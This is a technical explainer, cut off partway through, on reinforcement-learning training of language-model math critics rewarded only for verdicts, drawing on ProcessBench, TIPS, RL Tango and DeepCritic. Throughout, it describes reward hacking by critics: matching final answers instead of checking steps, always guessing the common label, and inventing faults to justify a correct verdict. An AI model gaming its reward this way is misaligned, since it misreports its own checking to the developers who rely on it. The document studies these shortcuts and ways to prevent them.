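# Training math critics to check steps when they are rewarded for verdicts

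## How a math critic can earn its reward without checking the steps

A math critic is a language model that reads a problem and a step-by-step solution, writes an analysis of the solution (the critique), and judges whether it is correct (the verdict). Developers use critics to choose among another model's solutions, and to provide rewards when they train models to solve problems or write proofs. Many critics have themselves been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a rule scores the model's outputs and an update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The easiest rule to apply to a critic scores only the verdict, giving one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, so no expert has to mark individual steps. But this rule also rewards a critic that reaches the right verdict without checking the steps, and researchers have proposed a range of changes to the reward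 or the training data to prevent this.

### Inputs, labels and updates

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, give their critic a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. The critic reasons in free text, marks each paragraph 1 for valid or 0 for invalid, and ends with one label for the whole solution. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, ask for a numbered analysis that ends in a single word, True or False. Both designs use a verdict-only reward, which is 1 when the final label matches the true one and 0 when it does not, regardless of the rest of the output. Fan and colleagues' critic could therefore mark every paragraph at random and still earn its reward if the final label was correct.

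The true label in that comparison is an outcome label, which covers the whole solution. For problems with a short answer, it usually comes from comparing the solution's final answer with a reference answer, which software can do at almost no cost. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded the critic with 1 minus the distance between its grade and the experts' grade, provided its output followed the required format. These expert grades cost far more, but each still covers a whole proof.

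A process label is finer, marking a single step as right or wrong or giving the position of the first wrong step. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort the sources of such labels into human annotation, automated pipelines and mixtures of the two, with fidelity falling as scale rises. Automated labels include Monte Carlo labels, which rate a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. A verdict-only reward is attractive because it uses no process labels.

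To turn rewards into updates, all three groups of critic builders use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant of it. The method goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For one input it samples a group of outputs, scores each of them, and computes

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) dropped this division because it gives extra weight to inputs where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail, and Fan and colleagues also leave it out. In both versions, every token of an output receives the same advantage, so a correct verdict raises the probability of the entire critique before it, even if the critique is unsound. If all outputs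 in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out, so the group contributes nothing to training.

### One coat, two solutions, three critics

An example shows how this affects a critic. A shop cuts the price of a 200-euro coat by 20%, then raises the reduced price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? The cut brings the price to 160 euros. The increase adds 20% of 160, which is 32, so the answer is 192 euros.

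Solution A runs as follows:

1. 20% of 200 is 40.
2. The price after the cut is 160.
3. 20% of 160 is 40.
4. 160 + 40 = 200.
5. The answer is 200.

Solution B has the same first two steps and then departs:

3. A 20% cut and a 20% rise always lose 8 euros.
4. 200 − 8 = 192.
5. The answer is 192.

Step 3 of solution B is false. The loss is 4% of the starting price, so it is 8 euros for a coat that starts at 200 euros but would be 4 euros for one that starts at 100. Solution B's final answer is still right, so answer matching marks solution A incorrect and solution B correct.

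Suppose three critics judge solution A. The careful critic checks the lines in order and stops at step 3, because 20% of 160 is 32, not 40. The answer-comparer solves the problem itself, gets 192, and concludes that the solution is wrong because it ends with 200. It names step 4 as the error because 200 first appears there, although 160 + 40 is indeed 200. The guesser was trained on data in which most solutions were wrong, so it outputs "incorrect" and makes up a fault, such as step 1 taking the percentage of the wrong amount.

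| Critic | Error named in A | Verdict on A | Reward | Error named in B | Verdict on B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful critic | step 3 | incorrect | 1 | step 3 | incorrect | 0 |
| Answer-comparer | step 4 | incorrect | 1 | none | correct | 1 |
| Guesser | step 1 | incorrect | 1 | step 1 | incorrect | 0 |

In practice, the three would be outputs that one model sampled for the same input. On solution A, each earns a reward of 1, so the mean is 1 and all three advantages are zero. Suppose a fourth output accepts the solution and earns 0. The mean falls to 0.75, the fourth output gets an advantage of −0.75, and the others get +0.25 each. GRPO then reinforces the invented fault in step 1 as much as the correct diagnosis of step 3.

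Training may even reinforce guessing more than checking. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each output, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this gives shorter successful outputs larger updates than longer ones. Fan and colleagues' objective keeps that averaging, so a two-line guess with the right verdict gets a larger update per token than a page of checking with the same verdict.

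The careful critic does worse on solution B. It rejects the solution because of step 3, but the outcome label is "correct", so it earns 0. The answer-comparer calculates 192, sees that the solution's answer is also 192, accepts it and earns 1. The guesser earns 0. The group's mean reward is therefore 1/3, which gives the answer-comparer an advantage of +2/3 and the other two −1/3 each. Over both solutions, the answer-comparer earns 2 points, while the careful critic and the guesser earn 1 each.

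The wording of the task can remove the penalty for finding a real error. Fan and colleagues define the final label as the correctness of the final answer, so a critic can mark step 3 of solution B invalid, call the answer right and keep its reward. But the reward now depends on judging whether 192 is correct, and the most direct way to judge that is to solve the problem again.

The same problem occurs outside mathematics. *VeriCUA* (2026) studies critics that judge whether software agents have completed tasks on a graphical interface, and that can probe the interface before they decide. A reward for correctness alone gives a right verdict the same score whether or not the critic probed. *VeriCUA* therefore makes the reward also depend on whether the critic probed, with larger penalties for wrong verdicts issued without a probe. The math critics described here have no probe to use. The only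 trace of their checking is the text of the critique, which a model can produce without checking anything.

### The three shortcuts

A critic can earn its reward by comparing answers whenever it can solve the problem itself and the label depends on the final answer. People who design critics and benchmarks evidently expect this. The grading prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes an instruction not to re-solve the problem unless a single local derivation is trivially needed. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions to recent Olympiad problems, uses mostly open-ended questions so that a critic can't rely on having seen the answer in training. Neither precaution measures how often critics take this shortcut, but the shortcut passes every solution of type B, where the final answer is right and a step is wrong. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025),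 experts checked solutions with correct final answers and found wrong steps in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% for the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of these sets, a "correct" label from answer matching is therefore wrong about the reasoning slightly more than half the time.

A critic can earn reward without doing any mathematics by always guessing the more common label. Yang and colleagues trained a critic on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and it soon drifted towards answering "False" to everything, which earns an average reward of about 0.75 on such data. GRPO makes this habit hard to unlearn, because when every sampled output for an input has the same verdict, the rewards are identical, the advantages are zero, and no update corrects the critic. Yang and colleagues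 solved the problem by sampling right and wrong solutions at a ratio of 1:1, which lowers the average reward for a constant verdict to 0.5. Balancing the labels does not remove subtler cues. In Zheng and colleagues' Omni-MATH cases, erroneous solutions average 8.6 steps and correct ones 7.4, so length alone carries some information about the label.

A critic that invents faults may have reached its verdict by either of the other routes, or from a vague but accurate impression that the solution is bad, and then needs something to put in the critique. In Shao and colleagues' first training design, the critic could predict the right grade for a flawed proof, list problems that did not exist, and still receive full reward, which they describe as a critical vulnerability. They later added a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the named errors are real and justify the grade. The average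 quality of the critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The size of that gain deserves some caution, because the meta-verifier had also helped train the critic it was scoring. The accuracy of the grades stayed the same, so measuring it alone would have shown no difference between the two critics.

Yang and colleagues roughly estimate how often a right verdict comes with a wrong critique. They had a small model write critiques with the reference solution in view, kept only those with the right verdict, and checked samples of 30 by hand. Between 76.7% and 80.0% had accurate content, so about a fifth had a faulty analysis despite the right verdict. The samples are too small for a more precise estimate. A later critic was first trained on these critiques, including the faulty ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) lists related failures in a prompt for reviewing critiques: a correct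 label with an incorrect or incomplete explanation, and a final verdict that does not match the analysis of the steps.

### Three things to measure

An evaluation that covers only verdicts does not reveal these shortcuts. Verdict accuracy is the share of solutions on which the critic's verdict matches the label. Splitting it into two rates is more informative. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid solutions that the critic accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects. A critic that always says "incorrect" scores 75% accuracy on Yang and colleagues' unbalanced data, with a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%. Untrained critics often accept too much instead. Among the models that Pandit and colleagues prompted to act as critics, the weaker ones accepted nearly every step, with a TPR close to 100% and a TNR close to 0%.

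First-error localization requires more than a verdict, because the critic must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. On solution A, all three critics give the right verdict, but only the careful one names the right step.

Finally, a critic can give the right verdict and locate the error but explain it wrongly. For example, it could name step 3 of solution A but say that 20% of 160 is 30, when it is 32. A simple match against a label doesn't detect this, so a human expert or another model has to read the critique.

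ProcessBench is a widely used test of the second ability. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open Qwen and Llama models solve problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because models break their text into paragraphs differently, another model re-divided the solutions into steps of comparable size. The team then drew 400 solutions from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the other three sets, for a total of 3,400. Half of the solutions from each set had right final answers and half had wrong ones.

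Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the earliest error in each solution. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or a missing justification. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded the solutions on which three never agreed, about 30% of the total. The label is the index of the first wrong step, counted from 0, or −1 if there is none. Solutions A and B would both be labeled 2.

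The benchmark stops at the first error because people can reasonably disagree about whether to call a later step correct when it builds on that error. In step 4 of solution A, for example, 160 + 40 = 200 is valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

Even the first error is not always obvious. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions that were not discarded. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be inaccurate, particularly on the hardest problems, and that discarding solutions may have removed some of the most difficult cases.

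For the score, let *a* be the share of erroneous solutions on which the critic names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of fully correct solutions on which it reports no error. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a critic that does well on only one of them scores poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted 100% of the correct GSM8K solutions but located only 15.5% of the errors, which gives it an F1 of 26.8, compared with an ordinary average of 57.8. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the opposite fault. It located 40.6% of the errors but accepted only 4.7% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 8.4. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula with TPR and TNR. On the localization task, their TNR counts an erroneous solution only if the critic names the right step. Rejecting solution A for step 4 therefore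 raises TNR on the verdict task but not on the localization task.

On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, a critic can give perfect verdicts on final answers and still score poorly at finding errors. Of the 1,000 solutions, 500 have right final answers, but only 241 are free of errors. A critic that solved every problem correctly and only compared answers would match all 1,000 outcome labels, so no verdict-only reward could improve it. It would accept all 241 valid solutions. Of the 759 erroneous ones, it would reject the 500 with wrong answers and pass the 259 with right answers, for a TNR of 65.9%. If it also correctly identified the step with the error in a third of its rejections, it would locate 22% of the errors and its F1 would be 36.

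Real critics also score higher at judging whole solutions than at finding the first error. On Hard2Verify, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B scored 83.3 on the first task and 45.3 on the second, while GPT-5 scored 89.5 and 69.7. Part of the gap comes from the prompts. When Pandit and colleagues derived the first error from step-by-step labels instead of asking for it directly, gpt-oss-20B rose to 57.8 and GPT-5 to 75.7. Naming a step is also harder than rejecting a solution. These figures come from prompted models, so they show that the two abilities are separable but not how a verdict-only reward affects them.

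Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a verdict-only reward. Its verdict accuracy rose quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. They suggest that a weaker model may satisfy the objective through a shortcut, by learning to predict whether a solution is ultimately wrong while its judgments of the steps remain incomplete or weakly grounded. A version of the same model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning improved on both measures, so this reward does not always cause the decline.

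A good F1 doesn't show how well a critic does on the third measure, the accuracy of its explanations. Two PhD-level annotators read the output of one of Fan and colleagues' more successful critics, a trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The critic located the first error in 47 of them. Its explanation was also accurate in 38 of those 47, but in the other nine it pointed to the right step for a wrong or inadequate reason.

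## When rewarding the verdict alone is enough

A critic rewarded only for its verdicts can still learn to check steps, even though the reward allows shortcuts. Fan and colleagues trained critics with only this reward, and several became much better at finding the first wrong step. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), needs no process labels or second model. A more elaborate reward has to outperform TIPS to justify its added complexity.

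### How TIPS works

The method builds on the step checking that untrained models already do. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open four-billion-parameter model, a solution claiming that 0 raised to a huge power equals 1 because any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. The model went through it paragraph by paragraph, pointed out that the solution had swapped the base and exponent when applying the rule, and then rejected the answer. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so if such checks make a correct verdict more likely, rewarding correct verdicts should also make the checks more common.

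The critic therefore reasons in writing before it labels the paragraphs and gives its verdict. A paragraph gets a 0 if it is wrong or relies on an earlier wrong one, so the first 0 marks the first error. After training, people use these unrewarded labels.

The training set is small, with 3,200 solutions from SCAN-Pro, a public dataset that *SCAN* (2025) built from MATH's training problems using small Qwen and Llama models. SCAN-Pro includes Monte Carlo labels for the steps, but TIPS uses only the outcome labels. Fan and colleagues trained two versions of the same small model, one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason at length before answering. Each version went through the solutions once, in about 100 batches of 32. The table gives ProcessBench F1 before and after training.

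| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

For comparison, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus averaged 79.4 and 79.3 when prompted as critics, and o1-mini averaged 87.9. GenPRM-32B, a much larger critic trained on a stronger model's rationales and Monte Carlo labels, reached 77.6.

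Outcome labels had not worked this well before. AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM also learn step scores from outcome labels, but their models output only numbers, with no written reasoning. Fan and colleagues retrained both on the Instruct model with 197,000 solutions and got F1 scores of 45.3 and 41.5, well below the 63.8 the same model gets from prompting alone. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also finds that step annotations remain particularly important on ProcessBench for models that only score steps. The case for training without step annotations applies to critics that write out their reasoning.

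The gains also depend on how the critic is used. When Fan and colleagues used the critics to pick the best of eight solutions, training raised the Thinking model's average accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%, and the Instruct model's from 71.6% to 72.8%. A majority vote gets 67.8%, and a perfect choice would get 78.1%. Someone who only needs to choose among answers could use the prompted model and lose little accuracy.

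### Evidence that the critics check steps

The best of these scores is too high to come from comparing final answers alone. As calculated earlier, a critic that accepts every right answer can reject at most 65.9% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions. Even if it located the error in all of those and made no other mistakes, its F1 would be 79.4. The trained Thinking critic scored 80.0, so it must have found some wrong steps in solutions with right answers. The evidence for this is stronger than the small margin suggests, because the 79.4 limit assumes no other mistakes and the trained critic surely made some. The Instruct critic scored 69.0, which is below the limit, so we can't tell from its score whether it also found such steps.

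Better mathematical ability probably doesn't explain the models' gains as critics. Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead, rewarding correct final answers on a separate set of questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2026, a competition test, rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS raised F1 by 13.9 points, while the AIME score stayed at 53.3% and the score on a second competition, HMMT, fell from 36.4% to 31.8%. Similarly, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solves more AIME problems than the 4B Thinking critic (86.7% against 80.8%) but scores 4.9 points lower on ProcessBench.

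This control rules out better problem-solving as the source of the gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gain is new skill at checking. The untrained Thinking model solves 80% of AIME problems, so weak mathematics is unlikely to explain its score of only 52.1 on grade-school solutions. It may have flagged harmless steps or mishandled the labeling task in some other way, and 100 batches of training may have been enough to correct that. F1 alone cannot distinguish such a correction from closer checking. The result is equally good for a user, but a gain from better labeling would be smaller for a starting model that already labels steps sensibly.

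In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct model in the same way but told it to output the step labels and verdict directly, without reasoning. Its F1 started lower, at 47.5, and rose by 0.7 points, compared to 13.9 with reasoning. Verdict accuracy fell by 5.6 points, whereas with reasoning it rose by 17.6. The reasoning is clearly necessary for the method, though partly because it makes the outputs vary. Without it, outputs averaged 48 tokens instead of about 1,800, and their entropy, a measure of how much they vary, was 0.002 instead of 0.31. The label-only critic may have learned nothing because GRPO had almost no differences between outputs to compare, so the experiment doesn't show that step labels can't be learned without reasoning.

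The human audit described earlier limits what we can conclude from the F1 scores. The trained Instruct critic located and correctly explained the first error in 38 of 60 solutions, or 63%, with a sampling error of roughly 12 points either way. The audit does not measure how training changed the critic's explanations, because the annotators did not read the untrained model's critiques.

### A lower bound on step information

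Fan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a critic rewarded only for its verdicts to check steps. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known fact has an entropy of 0.

Let *D* be the true outcome label, *Y* the true step labels and *Z* the reasoning that the critic writes. Let *R* be the critic's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything. H(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the outcome given *R*. I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) is how much the written reasoning reduces uncertainty about the step labels once *R* is known. The aim is to show that I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) cannot be too small.

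The derivation begins with the outcome. By definition,

I(*Z*; *D* | *R*) = H(*D* | *R*) − H(*D* | *R*, *Z*).

The critic's verdict follows from *R* and *Z*, so someone who has both knows at least as much about *D* as someone who has only the verdict. If the verdict is wrong with probability *p*, Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that remains after seeing it to

H_b(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

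Therefore I(*Z*; *D* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*p*). If a critic is accurate but could not predict the outcome in advance, its reasoning must contain information about the outcome.

To get from the outcome to the steps, count the information that *Z* carries about *Y* and *D* together in two orders:

I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) + I(*Z*; *D* | *Y*, *R*) = I(*Z*; *D* | *R*) + I(*Z*; *Y* | *D*, *R*).

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it can only make the right side smaller. The second term on the left cannot exceed H(*D* | *Y*, *R*), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. Putting this together gives

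I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*p*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

In words, the step information in the reasoning is at least the verification difficulty, minus the outcome error, minus the step-outcome residual.

Suppose the difficulty is 0.9 bits, the critic gets 10% of verdicts wrong and the residual is 0.2 bits. A 10% error rate subtracts 0.469 bits from the bound, which is then 0.9 − 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.231 bits. Now suppose the length or style of a solution reveals much of the outcome, so that the difficulty falls to 0.5 bits. The bound becomes −0.169 bits, which guarantees nothing because information is never negative.

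The residual depends on how often wrong steps lead to right answers, and Zheng and colleagues' counts for ProcessBench give a rough estimate. They discarded the rare solutions with wrong answers but no wrong step, so in their data every fully valid solution has a right answer, and all the residual uncertainty comes from erroneous solutions, some of which end in right answers. The residual is at most 0.11 bits for GSM8K, 0.37 for MATH, 0.53 for OlympiadBench and 0.70 for Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions in each set have right answers, so the difficulty is at most 1 bit. With 10% of verdicts wrong, the best bound these figures support is about 0.42 bits for GSM8K, 0.16 for MATH, zero for OlympiadBench and less than zero for Omni-MATH.

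TIPS still improved F1 on Omni-MATH by more than 20 points with the Thinking model. But the training problems came from MATH, where the verdict is much more informative about the steps. The result therefore shows that checking learned on moderately hard problems carries over to harder ones, but not that training on Olympiad problems with answer-matching labels would work as well.

The gains were smaller on tasks outside mathematics, where the link between steps and outcomes is looser. Fan and colleagues trained three critics on records of software agents that search for information and use tools. First-error accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, but one critic's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on one of the four test sets. They attribute this to failures that no single step causes, such as an action the agent never took.

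Even a comfortable lower bound on the information in the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains faithful step labels. Suppose the answer-comparer from the coat example solves every problem in its written reasoning and always gives the right verdict. With the numbers above, its reasoning carries at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 bits about the step labels, because a wrong answer implies a wrong step somewhere. The critic has satisfied the bound without looking at any step. By comparison, picking one wrong step out of eight equally likely candidates takes 3 bits.

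The verification-difficulty term does not detect this shortcut either. It falls when the critic can guess the outcome before reasoning, as with a length cue, but not when the critic works out the answer while reasoning. The theorem makes it plausible that a critic rewarded only for verdicts will check steps, but tests like ProcessBench are needed to show whether it does.

### Choosing a starting model and knowing when to stop

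TIPS failed most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without training in long reasoning, whose F1 declined as described earlier. F1 did not decline under the same reward for the version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the model's prior ability made the difference. Fan and colleagues recommend TIPS for models that already reason well step by step.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only correct answers. To test whether the model's answers depended on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. During training, the reasoning came to affect the answer less on 19 of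 the 40 tasks and became less useful to the second model on 17. Reasoning that scored well on either measure at the start tended to score well at the end.

A little fine-tuning on good examples changed this. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the second model's success measure ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them. These models were solvers, not critics, and worked mostly on puzzles outside mathematics, so the numbers won't carry over. But the truncation test would work on a critic too. If the verdict is already fixed after the first line of the critique, the remaining lines did not produce it.

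Some models need fine-tuning before they can learn from a verdict-only reward. Yang and colleagues found that their Qwen2.5-Math base model produced almost no usable critiques and sometimes just repeated its instructions or the solution. They had to fine-tune it on example critiques before starting reinforcement learning.

For a model that starts well but may deteriorate, Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses begin to get shorter. This rule needs no process labels. By that point, further training has little left to gain on the verdict, and the shorter responses may mean that the critic is dropping checks that are no longer needed to earn its reward. GRPO's bias towards shorter successful outputs may also contribute to the shortening. Fan and colleagues say that the rule reduced the decline in their experiments, but they do not report how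 much F1 it saved.

Verdict accuracy alone would be a poor signal of how well a critic checks steps. Fan and colleagues found correlations of 0.78 to 1.00 between verdict accuracy and step-level scores during training for three models. But any two rising curves will correlate strongly, and the two measures can diverge, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A trainer who has step labels for even a few hundred held-out solutions can measure any decline in step-level scores directly.

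In a critic that kept improving, by contrast, responses kept growing longer. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a reasoning model with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its verdict accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, quickly at first and then slowly. They chose the final version by its score on the same problems, so the 94.5% is somewhat inflated.

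Shi and Jin report that the longer responses included both forward checking, which examines each step, and backward checking, which tests whether a result fits the conditions of the problem. Backward checking is mathematically sound, but it can confirm a final answer without examining how the solution reached it. They did not measure first-error localization. They also tested the critic on ten Olympiad proofs, which have no final answer to check, and experts judged nine of its verdicts correct. It accepted both valid proofs and found problems in seven of the eight flawed ones. This is encouraging for a critic trained only on problems with final answers, although a critic that rejected all ten proofs would have been right about eight.

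### Training a solver and a critic together

TIPS trains its critic on a fixed set of solutions, whereas *RL Tango* (2025) trains a critic alongside the model whose solutions it judges, so that each provides material for the other. The solver starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the critic from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics. After 40 warm-up updates for the critic, training alternates three solver updates with one critic update.

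The solver earns a reward for a right final answer and smaller rewards for its steps. Each of a solution's *K* steps adds 1/*K* if the critic calls it correct and subtracts 1/*K* if the critic calls it incorrect. The weight on these step rewards shrinks during training, from 0.1 to 0.001 in the GRPO version, so that the solver has less chance to exploit the critic's mistakes.

The critic's reward is 1 for a right verdict plus up to 0.8 for format. The format part requires an analysis and a judgment for every step, with matching numbers. It prevents the critic from skipping the step list, but it does not depend on whether the judgments are correct.

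Early in training the solver was wrong most of the time, and the critic soon called everything incorrect, much as Yang and colleagues' critic did on unbalanced data. *RL Tango* corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions with the same outcome, right or wrong. If three in four solutions are wrong, each right one counts √3 (about 1.7) times as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions still carry more weight in total, so this is a milder correction than sampling both kinds equally.

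*CoVerRL* (2026) shows that such a collapse can severely harm the solver when the two models depend on each other. It tests an earlier combination of methods in which a majority vote among the solver's answers replaces the reference answer. The critic came to reject nearly everything, right or wrong, and the solver's final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. *CoVerRL* avoids the collapse by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples and by replacing PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, with GRPO. Because it made both changes, balancing the examples may not fully explain the improvement.

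Even when the training data has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a critic can earn its reward by judging the problem instead of the solution. This happens if every solution to a hard problem is wrong and every solution to an easy one is right. Shi and Jin therefore dropped problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Without this filter, their critic was less accurate than with it, and the gap grew as training went on.

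*RL Tango* offers two kinds of evidence that step checking emerges from such a reward. On ProcessBench, the trained critic averaged an F1 of 43.9, while a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6. The best step-scoring model of similar size in the comparison, Skywork-PRM-7B, averaged 42.1. Skywork did better on GSM8K and MATH, but the *RL Tango* critic did better on OlympiadBench (37.8 against 22.9) and Omni-MATH (36.3 against 21.0). The solver also benefited, averaging 46.1% on five competition-level benchmarks after 200 updates, compared with 37.0% when it trained on final answers alone.

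The other evidence comes from a toy task in which the solver joins the last letters of a list of words, adding one letter per step, so software can check every step. A smaller solver and critic trained together on this task, and the critic's F1 on individual steps rose along with its F1 on verdicts, although only the verdict and format earned reward. When the solver was frozen, the critic soon stopped improving. *RL Tango* concludes that a critic needs a changing supply of solutions to keep learning.

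The toy task is about as favorable to this argument as a task could be. One wrong letter makes the final string wrong, so the step labels determine the outcome and the residual in Fan and colleagues' bound is practically zero. The critic also has no quicker way to judge the string than looking up each letter. Competition mathematics lacks both properties, since a wrong step can precede a right answer and a critic can often find the answer another way.

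One of the critic's printed outputs illustrates the gap. The problem asks for how many integers *n* a certain expression containing log *n* is a real number. The solution correctly finds that the sign can change where log *n* is 0, 2 or 3, but its eleventh step divides the range at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The critic accepts the first ten steps, rejects the eleventh and gives the right verdict. However, it rejects the step on the grounds that the interval from 0 to 1 should not be considered because *n* must be an integer, which confuses *n* with log *n* and misses the actual mistake. The output would still count as a correct localization on ProcessBench and earn the full reward in training.

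In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that *RL Tango* assumes models "implicitly become a stepwise judge". They report an F1 of 61.9 for their own critic, which they trained with labels for parts of solutions. Their critic and *RL Tango*'s both came from the Qwen2.5-7B family. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller but newer model, reached 85.2 without step labels, so the starting model can matter more than the reward. To find out whether a new reward helps, a trainer has to compare it with verdict-only training of the same model on the same solutions, stopped before the model's step judgments get worse.

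## Rewarding the critic for naming the first wrong step

The most direct way to make a critic look at the steps is to reward it for finding the first one that is wrong. The critic still reads the whole solution and writes a critique, but it ends with a step number, or with −1 if it finds no error. The reward is

*r* = 1 if the predicted index equals the labeled index, and 0 otherwise.

A critic that rightly reports no error also earns 1.

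### How the reward changes the value of guessing

On solution A from the coat example, the careful critic correctly names step 3 and earns 1. The answer-comparer names step 4 and the guesser names step 1, so both earn 0. The group's mean is 1/3, which gives the careful critic an advantage of +2/3 and the other two −1/3 each. With a verdict-only reward, all three earned 1, so GRPO got no training signal. The rewards are the same on solution B, where the careful critic names step 3 again, the answer-comparer reports no error and the guesser invents one.

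A random guess is also less likely to be right. Solution A has five steps, so a critic that picks randomly from those steps and "no error" is right 1 time in 6, compared with 1 time in 2 for a random verdict.

A critic can do better than picking a step at random. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every step has the same chance of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, so earlier steps are more likely. With a 20% error rate per step, the first error in a five-step solution falls on step 1 in 20% of cases and on step 5 in only 8%. Another 33% of solutions have no error, so "no error" is the best constant answer. In training data with equal numbers of valid and invalid solutions, that answer earns an average reward of 0.5, the same as under a verdict-only reward. Although the new reward discourages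 rejecting every solution, a critic can still do well by accepting them all.

It also makes an unsure critic more reluctant to reject. Suppose the critic thinks a solution is wrong with probability *w*, and that if it is wrong, the step it would name is the right one with probability *q*. Naming the step earns *wq* on average and reporting no error earns 1 − *w*, so naming a step pays only if

*w* > 1 / (1 + *q*).

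A critic that can find the error half the time should reject a solution only when it is more than two-thirds sure the solution contains an error. If it can find the error one time in five, it needs to be more than 83% sure. Under a verdict-only reward, the threshold is always 50%.

### DeepCritic

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had noticed that such models tend to repeat a solution's reasoning and then agree with it, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned the model on about 4,500 critiques that examined solutions more closely.

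Yang, Chen and colleagues generated these seed critiques with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using solutions from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for individual steps. The larger model first critiqued each step separately, up to the first wrong one. It then wrote a second critique, which either checked the step by a different method or looked for flaws in the first critique. For each step, the researchers sampled 16 second critiques and chose one whose judgment matched the human label. They kept only solutions with a match for every critiqued step, and had the model merge each pair of critiques into one.

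The first critique had misjudged 1,303 of the 27,806 steps in the final data, so the small model also trained on examples of a critic correcting itself. The data included 4,100 wrong steps. Each critique stops at the first error, so roughly nine in ten solutions were flawed.

They trained two versions with reinforcement learning (GRPO), sampling eight critiques per solution. One version used 40,700 solutions with human labels from PRM800K, and the other used 14,200 solutions with automatic Monte Carlo labels. The table gives the average F1 over six test sets: the four parts of ProcessBench, a held-out part of PRM800K, and MR-GSM8K (solutions to grade-school math problems). The last two columns break down the results for the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench.

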